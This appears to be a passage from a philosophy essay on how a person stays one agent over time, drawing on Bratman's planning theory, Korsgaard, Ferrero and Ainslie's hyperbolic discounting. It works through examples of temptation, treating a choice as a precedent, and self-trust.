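A program can pass messages in both directions between two copies of a model, but a person can leave messages only for her later self. If a woman leaves a note by the kettle on Monday night reminding herself to ring the bank before ten, she can act on it or ignore it on Tuesday, but she can't ask her Monday self what the call was about. Bratman (2017) points out in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that what a person does now can affect what she does later, but not the other way round. At most, she can act now on a guess about what she will do later.

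Being one agent over time is the hardest case for the speed criterion. Two stations a light year apart can still exchange signals that take a year to arrive, but a person on Tuesday can't send any signal back to Monday. If the parts of a self must signal to each other in both directions, nobody is one agent from one day to the next. Most people would reject that requirement rather than accept this conclusion.

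The missing signal matters less for some purposes than for others. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back a moment later without sending the correction to her earlier self. A person can likewise fix many of Monday's mistakes on Tuesday. But while two ships in formation can each steer towards the other, an earlier self can't correct a later one. If a person's aims drift, only her later self can correct the drift, and that self already has the changed aims.

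### Leaving plans for later selves

Korsgaard's case for a person's unity over time starts from what people choose to do. She doesn't think that having the same body from day to day is enough. Careers and friendships take years, and healthy habits make sense only if the person will be there to benefit. Korsgaard argues that someone is one continuing person because she has one life to lead, which reverses the usual assumption that people lead one life because they are one person.

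Korsgaard thinks it is misleading to describe this as cooperation between successive selves who need each other's help, because that assumes today's self already has reasons of its own and then asks why it should help tomorrow's. A student nurse has a reason to miss a party and revise because she already thinks of herself as someone who is becoming a nurse. She isn't doing a favour for whoever will sit the exam. Korsgaard also allows that a person can change enormously and remain the same person, provided that she makes the change herself. On this view, a coward who chooses a drug that gives her courage keeps her identity, but she might not if a surgeon altered her without asking.

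Bratman describes how plans connect one day to the next. Someone who decides to visit her sister on Saturday no longer has to ask what to do that day, but she does have to work out how to get there, and she turns down a dinner that would clash. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) adds that planning suits creatures with limited resources, who can't think everything through again whenever they act. A policy, such as never answering work messages on Sundays, settles what to do on occasions that recur. A plan can also survive changes to its details, as when a law student switches from criminal law to tort law but keeps her plan to earn the degree.

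Bratman compares this structure to people acting together. When two people carry a sofa, each intends that they carry it partly through the other's intention, and each fits the details to what the other is doing. Similarly, on Monday a person intends that her own intention on Tuesday will complete the job, and on Tuesday she fits the details to what she has already arranged. Bratman doesn't think the person is literally two agents. He also rejects the suggestion that her Monday self and Tuesday self strike a bargain, because the Monday self will be gone before the Tuesday self keeps or breaks it.

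Bratman's account counts some reasonable changes of mind as failures of unity. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay and later decides to fight, and that neither choice goes against his values, because he can't rank them. He governs himself on both occasions, and he has a good reason for each choice, as the starving gazelle did each time it turned round. But Bratman thinks he governs himself less well over time than if he had kept to his first decision.

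In *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, Ferrero (2022) doubts that an earlier decision can secure a later self's support. He uses *temporal self* for the few seconds within which someone can directly think, decide and act. A person can reach the rest of her life only through memory, anticipation and the lasting effects of what she does. Her *practical standpoint* (whatever determines what she stands for) may concern the next thirty years, but it guides her only if she accepts it again at each moment.

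A person might tell herself to keep to a plan because it was hers. Ferrero thinks this argument fails. If "hers" means only that the same continuous human being made the plan, her whole outlook may have changed since. If it means that she shares the planner's standpoint, she is assuming she shares it when she has yet to decide whether to. An earlier self can therefore only invite a later one to share its standpoint, and people usually accept without noticing the invitation.

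A later self can also cooperate with an earlier one while keeping a separate standpoint, as two colleagues do. Ferrero describes people whose activities repeat every day and who have no long-term concerns. They might be fully unified within each day but treat decisions about a pension as a negotiation with someone else. This limits what Korsgaard can show, because although any choice commits a person to some stretch of the future, that stretch might not extend past the end of the day.

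Sharing a standpoint over time also makes selves hard to count. Ferrero adapts Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who expects to lose them. If the ideals fade slowly, the man at forty may share part of his standpoint with himself at twenty and another part with himself at sixty, although his standpoints at twenty and sixty have nothing in common. Counting him as one self would group the men of twenty and sixty together despite their opposite aims, but the change is too gradual to provide a dividing line between two selves.

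### When preferences reverse

A later self can reject a plan without any lasting change of outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses series of choices that serve a person's concerns badly, although each choice seems to serve them well. Temptation often produces such a series, and Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, explains it by how the value of a reward falls with delay:

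> value = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the reward's value if received immediately, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per day and a woman can either watch a late film or go to bed. The film is worth 6 when it starts. Sleep is worth 10, but she gets the benefit a day later, when she is rested.

| Days until the film | Value of film | Value of sleep | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
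| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | sleep |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | sleep |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | sleep |
| ½ | 4.0 | 4.0 | neither |
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | film |

Her preference reverses half a day before the film, though she has learned nothing new. This couldn't happen under exponential discounting, where each day of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. If each day halved the value, the film would be worth more than sleep both on the night (6 to 5) and the night before (3 to 2.5), so she would have planned all along to watch it.

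Experimenters have found such reversals in people and pigeons. Ainslie reports that people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years often did not when three years were added to both delays. Because even the earlier payment was a year away, he doubts that the excitement of an immediate reward explains every reversal.

The woman could avoid the problem by giving away her television that morning. Ulysses similarly had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Bratman calls this self-management rather than self-government, because Ulysses isn't governing himself while he strains at the ropes. Self-management needs only one-way influence, but it treats the later self as an opponent.

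### Treating one choice as a precedent

Ainslie thinks the woman can resist while the film is on offer if she stops deciding about tonight separately. Suppose she had to choose the same option for tonight and the next three nights. The four nights of sleep are worth 5 + 3.33 + 2.5 + 2, or 12.83, and the four films are worth 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5, or 12.5. She would now choose sleep, because she already prefers sleep on the later nights and their values shrink slowly enough for that preference to outweigh tonight's temptation. With exponential discounting, the ratio would stay at 6 to 5 in favour of the films however many nights she included.

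Some experiments support this effect. Ainslie describes a study in which Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students five choices between a smaller, earlier sum of money and a larger, later one. Many more students chose the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at once than when they expected to make them days apart. The same happened with slices of pizza. Rats also chose a larger, later drink of sugar water more often when one choice covered three trials.

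But the woman doesn't have to choose for all four nights at once. She can watch the film tonight and promise herself an early night tomorrow. According to Ainslie, she ties the nights together by treating tonight's choice as a test case. If she gives in now, she will expect to give in tomorrow, so she risks losing the whole series of early nights. The woman on each night is then like a different player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all lose if everyone defects.

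This also answers Bratman's objection to bargains between selves. An earlier self can't punish a later one for breaking an agreement, but it doesn't have to. In Ainslie's example, a recovering alcoholic avoids a single drink because it would damage her confidence that she will stay sober, and without that confidence she has less reason to stay sober today.

We can work out how much confidence the woman needs. Let *p* be the chance that she will go to bed on each later night if she does so tonight, and *q* the chance if she watches the film. Going to bed costs her 1 point tonight. Over the next six nights, choosing sleep every time instead of the film is worth about 2.62 points to her now. Counting only those nights, she should go to bed if

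> (*p* − *q*) × 2.62 > 1

So tonight's choice has to raise her chance of going to bed on each of those nights by more than 38 percentage points. This explains why exceptions are so tempting. If tonight is her birthday, watching a film is weak evidence of what she will do on ordinary nights, so *p* and *q* are nearly equal and she can give in without losing much confidence. But she can find something special about almost any night.

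Ainslie thinks clear lines help because they leave less room for excuses. He cites studies in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, but only 5 per cent of overweight dieters kept the weight off. A smoker can resolve never to smoke again, but a dieter has to eat something. The comparison is only suggestive, since hunger also differs from nicotine craving in other ways.

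Bratman proposes a different source of willpower. He thinks a person may value governing her own life over time, and that this can change what she stands for when she is tempted. In the example, the woman would go to bed if keeping to her plan were worth slightly more than 1 point to her. She wouldn't need to predict the effect on later nights, but a stronger temptation could still outweigh the value she places on keeping to her plan.

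### Expecting to give in

Now suppose the woman expects to watch a film every night whatever she does tonight. Then *p* and *q* are both zero, and going to bed would gain her nothing on later nights, so she watches the film. She reasons the same way the next night. Her expectation is correct every time, so she never gets evidence against it. In game theory this is an equilibrium, because she can't do better by changing tonight's choice alone.

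If she instead expects to go to bed early every night until she first lapses, and never after that, she goes to bed early tonight, and this expectation is also correct. The films and her preferences are the same in both cases. Ainslie accepts that on his theory we can't always predict what someone will do from her incentives alone. Getting from the bad pattern to the good one is hard because she loses a point each early night and gets nothing in return until she begins to believe that the new pattern will last. The good pattern also requires that she not know which night is the last. If she knew, she would watch the film that night because she would have no later nights to protect. If she foresaw this, she would have nothing to protect on the night before either, and so on back to tonight.

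Someone can get stuck like this without any temptation or reversal of preference. Suppose a Portuguese course has 20 lessons that each take a student 1 point of effort, and she gains 50 points if she finishes and nothing otherwise. She should start if she expects to finish, but if she expects to give up after five lessons, starting would lose her 5 points, so she never begins. Yet every day of her life, she would like to have taken the whole course. Faster messages between her selves wouldn't help, because she already remembers her plans perfectly but lacks confidence that her later selves will do their part.

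Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, suggests a solution that recognizes both an agent that extends over time and the short-lived selves that compose it. In team reasoning, a member of a group asks "What should we do?" and then does her part of the best joint plan. A student who reasoned this way about her own life would start the course, because the best plan for all her selves is to take every lesson. She would still need to expect her later selves to reason the same way.

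Distrusting oneself can also make a person too rigid. A woman who has dieted successfully for years may refuse a slice of cake at her daughter's wedding because she believes that one exception would end the diet. She might prefer a rule that allowed for weddings, but she doesn't trust herself to stop there. She acts as one agent over the years more reliably than most people do, but she follows a stricter rule than she would if she trusted herself.

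### Sharing a plan without contact

If one-way messages can connect a person's days, they can connect other parts too. Bratman counts the building of a cathedral over several generations as a shared activity. The masons who lay the foundations may die before anyone starts on the roof, but later masons can take up their plan. So parts can act together without correcting each other. They don't even need any contact with each other if they all get the same plan from a common source, as the two probes that mapped the sky did.

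This objection to the speed criterion is serious but not decisive. Bratman treats the masons as many agents acting together, and nothing in his account makes them one self. A person keeps far more than a plan from one day to the next, including her body, her memories and nearly everything she has to gain or lose.

A defender of the speed criterion can best reply that a plan works only while circumstances stay roughly as expected. Bratman accepts that the links he describes may be missing when the world turns out differently. Suppose two walkers separate in the morning and agree to meet at a footbridge at four. That afternoon a flood carries the bridge away. One walker waits on the bank while the other sets off for the next bridge, and they don't find each other until one of them gets a phone signal. Like the ships' chart, their plan allowed only for what they could foresee.

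The reply works for the walkers but less well for one person over time. If a woman plans on Monday to cross the footbridge on Tuesday and finds it gone, she goes another way. She doesn't need to consult her Monday self, because that self isn't still walking towards the bridge. The defender could therefore revise the criterion so that only parts with something left to do must get the news in time. A person usually meets this criterion from one day to the next because she remembers the news.

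The revised criterion still doesn't help when someone's goals have changed. In Parfit's version of the story, the young nobleman signs a document that will give his land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. She can then answer the older man on the younger one's behalf, which provides the return signal that the younger man can't send himself. But her answer doesn't make them one agent, because the older man no longer shares the younger one's goal. Delay doesn't explain the division, since he may remember his youthful ideals perfectly.

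### Whether following a plan is a cognitive capacity

A defender of the capacity criterion could say that people stay unified over time because they can plan, and that planning is a form of thought. But some long activities need very little thought. Ferrero describes a pigeon that pecks at seeds for as long as it has seeds in front of it. The food benefits the pigeon for hours afterwards, though it needs no idea of anything beyond the next seed. The probes follow a complicated plan, but the thinking took place before launch.

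The persistence that saved the second gazelle isn't planning either. A ten-point margin can protect a task already under way, but a man who decides on Sunday to ring the dentist on Tuesday has no task under way on Monday. He has to keep some representation of the call until Tuesday.

The conference abstract *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) argues that someone with a plan must remember their commitment to it as well as facts about the world. It opposes models of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, in which every decision concerns only what to do next and memory supplies information about the likely results. The test case is someone who must do something unpleasant before Friday and can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday. People can plan to do such things early in the week and then do them. Defenders of these models might say that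 the task wasn't really unpleasant compared with the alternatives, that the person adopts a general policy because waiting grows riskier, or that she rehearses the whole sequence and stores it as a unit, but the abstract rejects all three explanations. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), by contrast, uses reinforcement learning to challenge Bratman's claim that forming an intention ends deliberation.

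Ainslie's theory offers another explanation of the test case. If the person treats Monday's choice as a precedent for every unpleasant task, she may act early because of what she expects to gain, without any special memory of a commitment. So the models may not need the kind of memory the abstract describes. But they would have to include her predictions about herself, which may take at least as much thought. When the rats chose for three trials at once, the experimenters had tied the trials together for them. Ainslie presumes that only humans can tie their own choices together by treating one as a precedent.

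Planning therefore seems to be a cognitive capacity, but a more modest one than reflecting on one's motives. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) lists the two separately, along with seeing oneself as an agent who persists over time. A man who never asks whether promotion is worth wanting can still plan for it for ten years. But planning unites a person's days only if her later selves receive her plans and accept them. Someone who forgot everything overnight and left no notes could plan brilliantly every morning, but she would never carry out a plan that took two days.
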